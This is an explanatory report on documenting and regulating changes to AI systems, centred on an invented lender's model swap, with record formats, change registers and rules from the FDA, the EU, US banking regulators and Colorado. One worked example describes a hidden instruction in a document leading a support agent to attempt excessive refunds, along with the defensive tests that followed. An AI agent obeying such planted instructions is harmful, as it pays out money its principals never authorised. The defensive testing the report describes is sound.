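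Each record can carry a digital signature, which helps show who produced it and that nobody altered it afterwards, though Abak points out that a person with a valid key can still sign a false report. The protocol doesn't require a record to include the exact version of the policy behind a decision, so the lender would have to add the versions of its credit policy and threshold. Abak describes the protocol as experimental. One outside developer has written software that produces records under an older version, and another has written software that checks records under the current one, but Abak doesn't claim that other organisations use the protocol.

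Neither format has a complete list of what a later reader needs. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, tries to provide one for decisions that were open to dispute. The reader should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it or see why that is impossible, and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these uses:

1. What did someone claim, and who was it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
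3. What material did the decision rest on?
4. Who or what decided?
5. Under which rule, and how did they apply it?
6. What status resulted, where does it apply and for how long?
7. What does that status not establish?
8. What must stay true for it to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the decision?
10. Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it?

For a model approval, people are most likely to leave out questions 7 and 8. Under question 8, the lender would write that a senior underwriter reviews every decline. Software teams already keep *architecture decision records*, short notes on a design choice, its context and its consequences. Brandes notes that these have no place to record who had authority, what the decision doesn't establish or how to challenge it.

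A record can have all the right headings and still be faulty. Brandes made 164 variants of three invented records, each variant having one defect. Checking them against the record format caught the 51 that lacked a required part but none of the other 113, which had faults such as an empty answer or a rule citing evidence that wasn't in the record. Additional checks can catch more of these faults, but no check of the record alone can show that it is true. For example, the lender's record could state that senior underwriters close every declined file when junior officers are doing it. An auditor could find this out by comparing the record with the user accounts that closed the files.

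Brandes also wants the decision-maker to write the record when making the decision, because a later record may be a justification invented after the fact. One automatic check flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. This seems a reasonable default for a credit committee, which could complete the record before the meeting ends.

These formats differ in what they describe, what prompts someone to write one, and who writes it. The register of evidence in *R-BED*, in the last row, is the most directly concerned with updates.

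| Record | Describes | Trigger | Author | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model | Release of the model | Usually the developer | Widespread |
| System card | A model and the software around it | Release of the system | Developer | Several large companies; Red Hat's automated version is a proposal |
| Fontys card | A model as the university offers it | Adding the model | University | Pilot with 300 users |
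| MERCI card | A round of testing | End of the round | Deploying team | One nonprofit |
| AIREP record | A decision and what followed | Each decision or later step | Software running the system | Experimental, with no outside users claimed |
| Brandes's record | A disputed decision | The decision | Whoever decides | Proposal, tried mainly on invented records |
| *R-BED* register | The evidence behind an approval | New evidence, a review date or a change | Deploying organisation | Proposal with an invented example |

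### When a model change invalidates only some of the evidence

Reynolds's rule was that a change reopens the claims that depend on it and leaves the rest alone. The register in *R-BED* is a way to keep track of this. Each piece of assurance evidence has an entry listing the exact configuration tested, the owner, a review date and the components on which the evidence depends. Those components can include prompts, permissions and steps in the workflow as well as the model. For each one, the organisation states whether the dependency is critical, relevant or peripheral. When something changes, it looks up the consequence:

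| Dependency | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means that nobody may use the evidence for new decisions until someone repeats the test, although it can support the existing approval until a set deadline. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again. When an approval depends on evidence that is invalid or needs retesting, the register only signals that a decision is needed, and the person who granted the approval must reconsider it.

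The worked example is an invented customer-support agent that answers questions and can start refunds up to a limit. Someone could hide an instruction in a document the agent reads, causing it to try to pay out too much. The agent did this in 3 of 20 tests with hidden instructions. Its reply to the customer could still have looked sensible, so testing only the replies might have missed the problem.

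None of the 25 forced attempts at an excessive refund led to a payment. With so few attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 13.7 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent interval), which is above the 10 percent limit the organisation had set beforehand. The claim that the system stops excessive refunds therefore remained unresolved.

The organisation then added a separate check on its own server, which the model could not influence, and asked a reviewer from outside the team to repeat the test. The agent still attempted excessive refunds, but none of 60 forced attempts succeeded, which lowered the upper bound on the success rate to 6.0 percent. All 60 attempts to view another customer's account also failed. These results were enough for a 30-day pilot on 5 percent of support tickets, with human approval of refunds still in place, but not for full release, because there was no evidence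 from realistic operation that the agent never completes an unauthorised refund.

Four pieces of evidence support the pilot. Under the table's rules, changes to the system would affect them as follows:

| Change | Refund test | Monitoring drill | Account-access test | Drill on detection speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small prompt edit | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change to account-access check | No effect | No effect | Retest | No effect |
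| Minor model update | Retest | No effect | Review | No effect |
| Major model update | Invalid | Review | Retest | No effect |

After a major model update, the claim about excessive refunds is unresolved again and the approval needs a new decision, but the organisation doesn't have to repeat the drill on detection speed. Under its own conditions, the pilot's approval lapses after any change of model version, even if much of the evidence still applies.

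For the lender, the main benefit is that the same register could also cover staff. The lender's evidence that reviewers catch wrong declines would list "senior underwriter reviews the file" as a critical dependency. Giving those files to junior officers would therefore count as a major change and invalidate that evidence.

The register's weak point is that people have to declare the dependencies and judge the size of each change. In the example, a small prompt edit, classed as a patch, leads to no review, but an engineer could easily have put the cap on message length that harmed Anthropic's coding product in the same class. The lender should make the prompt a critical dependency for any evidence about its summaries, so that even a small edit leads to a review. It would also need a limit on accumulated small changes, which the register does not yet handle. All the figures are invented, and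 nobody has tested whether organisations can keep such a register up to date at a reasonable cost.

### A change record for the lender

A small lender can use one change record instead of adopting any of these formats in full. The record would contain links to the provider's card and the test results, answers to Brandes's ten questions, and a list of the evidence that has lapsed. The head of lending, who owns the process, would draft it, and the credit committee would complete it when it decides.

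The record below is an illustration. The model names and OpenAI's shutdown date are real, but the lender, its test results and its decisions are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | GPT-6 Luna takes over from gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 January 2027. The prompt, guidance notes and threshold of 0.80 stay the same. |
| Proposed by | Head of lending |
| Why it needs a decision | OpenAI shuts down the old version on 14 January. The new one is more accurate overall but leaves out overtime pay more often. |
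| Evidence on the model | On 10,000 past applications, the versions disagreed on 600. The old version was right on 240 of these and the new one on 360. Summaries mention overtime in 88 percent of the files that contain it, down from 95 percent. |
| Evidence that lapsed | Underwriters' success with the old summaries. In a retest with the new ones, senior underwriters decided 178 of 200 declined files correctly. The 95 percent interval starts at about 84 percent, and the minimum is 80 percent. |
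| Evidence that still holds | The test files, their correct answers and the marking rules |
| Who may close declined files | Senior underwriters only. Junior officers lose this permission on 14 January because nobody has tested them with the new summaries. |
| Change to the decision path | Until the first review, senior underwriters also read one in 20 recommended approvals, chosen at random. |
| Notice to reviewers | "Since 14 January, summaries mention overtime less often. Check the payslips." Each underwriter confirms this before opening a file. |
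| Decision and rule | The credit committee approved the change on 7 January 2027. Lender policy requires no loss of overall accuracy and a reviewer success rate above the minimum. Both conditions hold. |
| Scope and expiry | Unsecured personal loans, until 14 July 2027. First review after 1,000 reviewed declines or on 14 April, whichever comes first. |
| Not established | That the model suits other loans, that junior officers can review its declines, or that it works for kinds of applicant missing from the test files |
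| Conditions | The model, prompt and threshold stay as listed, and a senior underwriter reviews every decline. If any of these changes, the head of lending reopens this record. |
| Can someone repeat the tests? | Partly. The lender keeps the files, the prompt and both versions' outputs, but it can't rerun the old version after 14 January. |
| If the new model fails | Underwriters process applications by hand. Going back to the old version is impossible. |
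| Challenges | Staff write to the head of lending, with a copy to internal audit. Applicants can ask for a second senior underwriter to review their file. |

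## What regulators count as a change and who may approve it

The lender's credit committee alone approved the switch to GPT-6 Luna. Whether the law allows that depends on which rules apply. Some rules regulate products, so what matters is whether the product has changed. Others regulate decisions about people, so a change in how staff use the same product can matter as much as new model weights.

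### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

In the United States, the manufacturer of an authorised medical device normally has to go back to the regulator, the FDA, before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That is slow for software that its maker retrains several times a year. Since a change in the law in 2022, the manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. The FDA reviews both, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission. The plan has three parts:

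- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how it will make and test them, including the data, the retraining method, the pass marks, and how it will release the update and tell users.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, singly and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

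*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on these plans is final, but its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifecycle is still a draft.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans so that a specialist reads those scans first. Its plan could cover retraining on images from a new type of scanner, as long as the software still finds a specified share of the strokes in a specified test. If the retrained version finds fewer, the company can't release it under the plan. It also can't use the plan to turn the software into a tool that diagnoses strokes, because planned changes have to keep the device within its intended use. For any change outside the plan, the company applies the usual criteria for whether it needs a new submission.

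A change in who acts on the output counts here only if it changes the device. The company would probably need a new submission if it rewrote its instructions so that nurses acted on the flags instead of specialists. A hospital that gave the flagged scans to a less experienced doctor would not be changing the device, and the FDA doesn't regulate how hospitals assign their staff.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

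The EU AI Act regulates an AI system together with its intended purpose. Its high-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness. Before a system intended for one of these uses goes into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on data, accuracy, record-keeping, human oversight and other matters. For credit scoring, the provider does this check itself.

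A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. A change made after the system goes on the market or into service is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning a change in advance. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider determined beforehand and described in its technical documentation. This is similar to the FDA's plan, but in credit nobody outside the company has to approve it. It is less clear how detailed the plan must be. "We will replace the model when the supplier retires it" is probably too vague, while a plan that names the tests and their pass marks is more likely to qualify.

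Deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The system's design must let those people understand its limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override its output. Before first using a system to score people's credit, a deployer must also assess how it would affect those people's fundamental rights. The assessment describes the process and the human oversight, and the deployer must update it when either changes. Letting junior officers close declined files would not normally require a new conformity assessment, but the lender would have to update its fundamental rights assessment and check that the juniors were competent.

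None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also largely exempts private companies' systems already in service when these duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. A lender that started using its scoring system in 2026 might stay outside the high-risk rules until its supplier retired another model, forcing the lender to redesign the system.

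### Bank supervisors and generative AI

The 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7 was the main US text on changes to bank models until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve and the two other federal bank regulators replaced it with joint guidance. The Federal Reserve published this as *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The version from the OCC, which regulates national banks, is *Model Risk Management* (2026), and it also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models.

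The new guidance covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes simple rules not based on such theories. On this reading, neither of the lender's main components is a "model", because the language model is generative and the 0.80 threshold is a simple rule.

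The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Even for the models it covers, supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law.

The guidance would still be useful to a bank with a traditional scoring model. How often the bank validates the model should depend partly on how often and how much the model changes. If the bank extends the model to a new use, sound practice is to consider more analysis and review the existing controls. It should validate a supplier's model even if it can't see the code. The bank approves all this itself, with what the guidance calls "effective challenge" from independent experts who have enough standing to get things changed.

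The guidance also ties scrutiny to *materiality*, which depends on the model's purpose and how much business relies on its output. A model that a bank uses for small overdrafts becomes more material when the bank starts using it for mortgages, even if the code hasn't changed. Materiality accounts for growing reliance on the model, but not for who reviews individual cases.

In April the agencies planned a formal request for information on how banks use generative AI, and in June The Daily Record (2026) reported that they had signalled closer scrutiny. A request for information creates no new duties, so for now a bank has to work out its own controls for a language model.

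### Drug manufacturing and reserved decisions

Annex 11 to the EU's good manufacturing practice guide sets the rules for computerised systems in drug manufacturing. Under the current version, which dates from 2011, a manufacturer may change a system, including its configuration, only through a defined procedure, and must check periodically that the system is still valid. The company approves its own changes, and inspectors look at the records later. A revised Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI went out for consultation in July 2025, and both are still drafts. The draft Annex 22 extends change control to the whole process, so replacing the person who checks a model's output could count as a change.

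The 2011 text already limits who may make one decision. If a company uses a computerised system to certify and release batches, the system must allow only a Qualified Person to do so and must record who it was. A Qualified Person is an expert whom EU law makes responsible for certifying each batch. The company must also record any change to access rights. A drug maker therefore couldn't approve a change that let a junior colleague certify batches in place of a Qualified Person. The credit rules discussed here don't similarly reserve loan refusals for senior underwriters.

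### When a score is already the decision

In Germany, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a credit score that a lender "draws strongly" on in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the agency could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it hadn't decided anything, and the lender wouldn't know how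 the score had been calculated.

Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, she can also ask for human intervention and contest the result.

The legal status of the score therefore depends on how the lender uses it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice gave no percentage, so it is unclear how heavily a lender can rely on the score before its legal status changes.

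Suppose the invented lender operates in the EU. While its senior underwriter reads the payslips and overrules half of the recommended declines, it is hard to argue that the score decides refusals. Once junior officers uphold 90 percent of them, that argument is much stronger, even though the model, prompt and threshold haven't changed. The 90 percent alone doesn't prove that the score decides, because the juniors might study each file and agree for good reasons. But if they read only the summary and the score, the lender would struggle to show that a person had made the decision. These duties would most likely fall on the lender and not on OpenAI, because the lender chose to score applicants and set the threshold.

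### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado has put a similar idea into law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including loan decisions. A tool does so if its output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking someone. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026). It replaces a broader 2024 AI law that never took effect.

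The law requires developers to notify their customers of any *material update* within a reasonable time. A material update is one that the developer knows, or should know, is likely to materially affect the tool's output, performance or stated purpose. The definition includes default settings and documentation, so it covers changes that the version name might not reflect. But the duty applies only if the developer marketed, configured or contracted the tool for such decisions, so a provider of a general-purpose model may not have to notify the lender.

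The deployer, again the organisation that uses the tool, must tell people about it beforehand. After an adverse decision, it has 30 days to explain the tool's role and tell the person how to request more information, including the tool's version number. The person can also ask for a human review, which the deployer must offer where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained and have authority to change the decision, and must consider the primary evidence without defaulting to the tool's output. Nobody has to approve an update or a new reviewer in advance. The attorney general enforces the law afterwards and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

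Much depends on what "materially influence" means in practice. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) put forward two possible tests:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| The output is too minor to count if | Its effect was trifling, trivial or incidental | It was not a substantial factor |
| Questions about the reviewer | Did she see the output before deciding? Did she see the primary evidence? | Did she analyse other information? Did she know the subject and have authority to change the decision? |
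| Evidence in the deployer's favour | She recorded her own judgement before seeing the output | She independently reviewed substantial information, and it supported the outcome |

Under both tests, the law would presume influence if the reviewer saw a score about the person and the decision matched it. The deployer could then try to prove otherwise.

The lender's underwriter sees the tool's summary and score before she reads the payslips. Under the first test, the tool probably influences her refusals. Under the second, the lender could argue that it doesn't, because she does her own analysis and has the knowledge and authority to decide differently. If her workload grows and she stops opening the payslips, the lender loses that argument and owes applicants the notices, explanations and reviews that the law requires. It would also lose the argument as soon as it gave the files to someone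 who could not approve a loan.

A small change in a model's output can also bring a tool under the law. Tools that only summarise information for human review are exempt, so the lender's tool might qualify if it dropped the score and kept the summaries. But under both proposed tests, any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" is an inference, and a model whose inferences affect decisions isn't only summarising. The tool could therefore lose the exemption if a new version added "income appears unstable" to a summary.

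The rules have since changed. The National Law Review's *Revised Draft Rules for the Colorado ADMT Act and Conversational AI Act* (2026) reports that the October draft settled on one standard, with a presumption the deployer can rebut, and describes it as closer to California's approach. Colorado adopted final rules in November. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, so a tool that handles existing borrowers may also be covered.

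Enforcement could still be delayed. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from adoption to ask a federal court to block the law. Under a court order, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion.

California's own rules start on the same day but have "vastly different thresholds" (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They cover tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. A person counts as involved only if she can interpret the output, analyses it along with other information, and has authority to change the decision. Taking away that authority could therefore bring an unchanged tool under the rules. However, much loan data falls outside California's privacy law because federal financial privacy law covers it.

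### The lender's changes under the credit rules

The table below is an interpretation of how the regulatory texts apply to the invented lender. It assumes that the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems have begun and apply to the lender's system.

| Change | EU AI Act | EU data protection law after SCHUFA | US bank guidance | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna replaces GPT-4.1 | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance | No new status unless reviewers rely on it more | Outside: generative AI | New version number for records and requests |
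| Threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.75 | Same test as for the new model | More approvals with no human involved | Outside: simple rule | Fewer recommended declines, but no new duty |
| Junior officers close declined files | No new assessment; check competence and update the rights assessment | Score may become the decision | No specific trigger | Influence is harder to deny; juniors may not qualify for reviews on request |
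| Senior underwriter stops opening payslips | Possible failure of oversight | Score may become the decision | No specific trigger | Influence is harder to deny |

Under the AI Act, the lender is probably a provider as well as a deployer. It built a credit-scoring system from a general-purpose model and put that system into use, so it can't leave the conformity assessment to OpenAI. In Colorado it is probably only a deployer, because the law doesn't treat a company as a developer if it builds a tool solely for its own use.

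If the lender hired a vendor to run the tool instead, the lender would still be responsible in Colorado, because whoever makes the decision keeps the deployer's obligations, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026). The statute also voids contract terms that would shift a company's liability for its own discriminatory use of such a tool to the other party.

Even where an entry is marked "outside", a US bank must follow fair-lending law and give applicants its specific reasons for refusing credit. In Colorado, the federal notice giving those reasons can also meet the state's disclosure duty if it includes the extra items the state requires.

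### Rules for a product and rules for its use

The best argument for rules tied to a defined product is that everyone can tell when they apply. The FDA can review the manufacturer's evidence for a device once on behalf of thousands of hospitals, and the manufacturer can work out from the device and its plan which updates need a new submission. It is much harder to tell when a rule based on a tool's influence applies. Two lenders could buy the same tool and have different duties because one has a more careful underwriter. That lender may also not know whether the rule applies to it, since the underwriter's habits change gradually.

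The US Chamber of Commerce made a related complaint about Colorado's October draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote that parts of the draft went beyond the statute and were unworkable. He asked the state to narrow the presumption of influence, publish a cost estimate, and either phase in the duties or delay them until at least twelve months after the final rules. He also pointed out that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding. The Chamber represents companies that would have to pay for compliance, so its view of what is workable is not neutral. But the request for a cost estimate is reasonable, especially with so little time before the law takes effect.

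Wider rules also give a lender a reason not to collect evidence that reviewers rely heavily on a score, if that evidence would create new duties. Colorado's presumption reduces this problem, because a lender with no records can't rebut it.

The argument for wider triggers is that product rules cover only part of the process that leads to a loan refusal. A company could escape a narrow rule by adding a reviewer who upholds every decision. Product rules can also require a lot of work for an update that changes no decisions, but none for the reassignment of declined files, which changes many. A periodic check such as functional continuity review would eventually catch such a reassignment, but it is voluntary, so a lender can skip it.

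Colorado's division of the work seems sensible because each party is responsible for what it can control. The developer reports changes to the tool, and the deployer answers for how its staff use it. This works less well when a lender uses a general-purpose model that its provider never marketed for lending, because the lender then has to find out about updates from the provider's changelog and its own tests.

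The same division would help under the AI Act. The lender could cover model replacements in its conformity assessment, with tests and pass marks, and update its rights assessment when its reviewers change. It would then have a plan for both kinds of change without repeating the whole assessment each time.

### A written control and a working one

Most of these rules rely on human review, but a written policy doesn't show that the review happens. An article on Mondaq distinguishes three things that people call a "control": the stated control is what the policy requires, the operating control is the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence of operation is the record showing that it was carried out.

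At the lender, the stated control is "a senior underwriter reviews every decline". The operating control includes user permissions that stop junior officers from closing declined files, and enough time for the senior underwriter to read them. The evidence might be a log of who closed each file and the underwriter's written reasons. The lender could have the stated control without the operating control or the evidence. If the head of lending changed the permissions but not the policy, the policy would still require senior review, but junior officers could refuse applicants without it. HITRUST's requirement covers only the model, so it would not reveal this.

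Mondaq suggests checking a control on eight points: its trigger, who carries it out, that person's information and authority, the timing, the evidence, the response and the feedback. Authority means what the person can do in practice. A reviewer who may reject any output but has to clear several hundred items by the end of the day has less authority than her job description gives her. Timing matters because a review after the refusal letter has gone out can correct a mistake but not prevent it.

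Updates affect the trigger for review most directly. If the lender's policy requires extra review for "high-risk AI", someone has to notice when a new model, new data or a new use makes the system high-risk. Otherwise the rule applies only to systems already identified as high-risk.

Even in good records, an approval under the underwriter's name shows only that someone used her account, not whether she opened the payslips. For a sample of files, the lender could have her write down her own decision before she sees the score. That would be direct evidence of independent judgement under Colorado's first proposed test, and would show how often she changes her decision after seeing the score. The lender would have to keep its compliance records for at least three years, so it should decide what to collect before the law takes effect in January.
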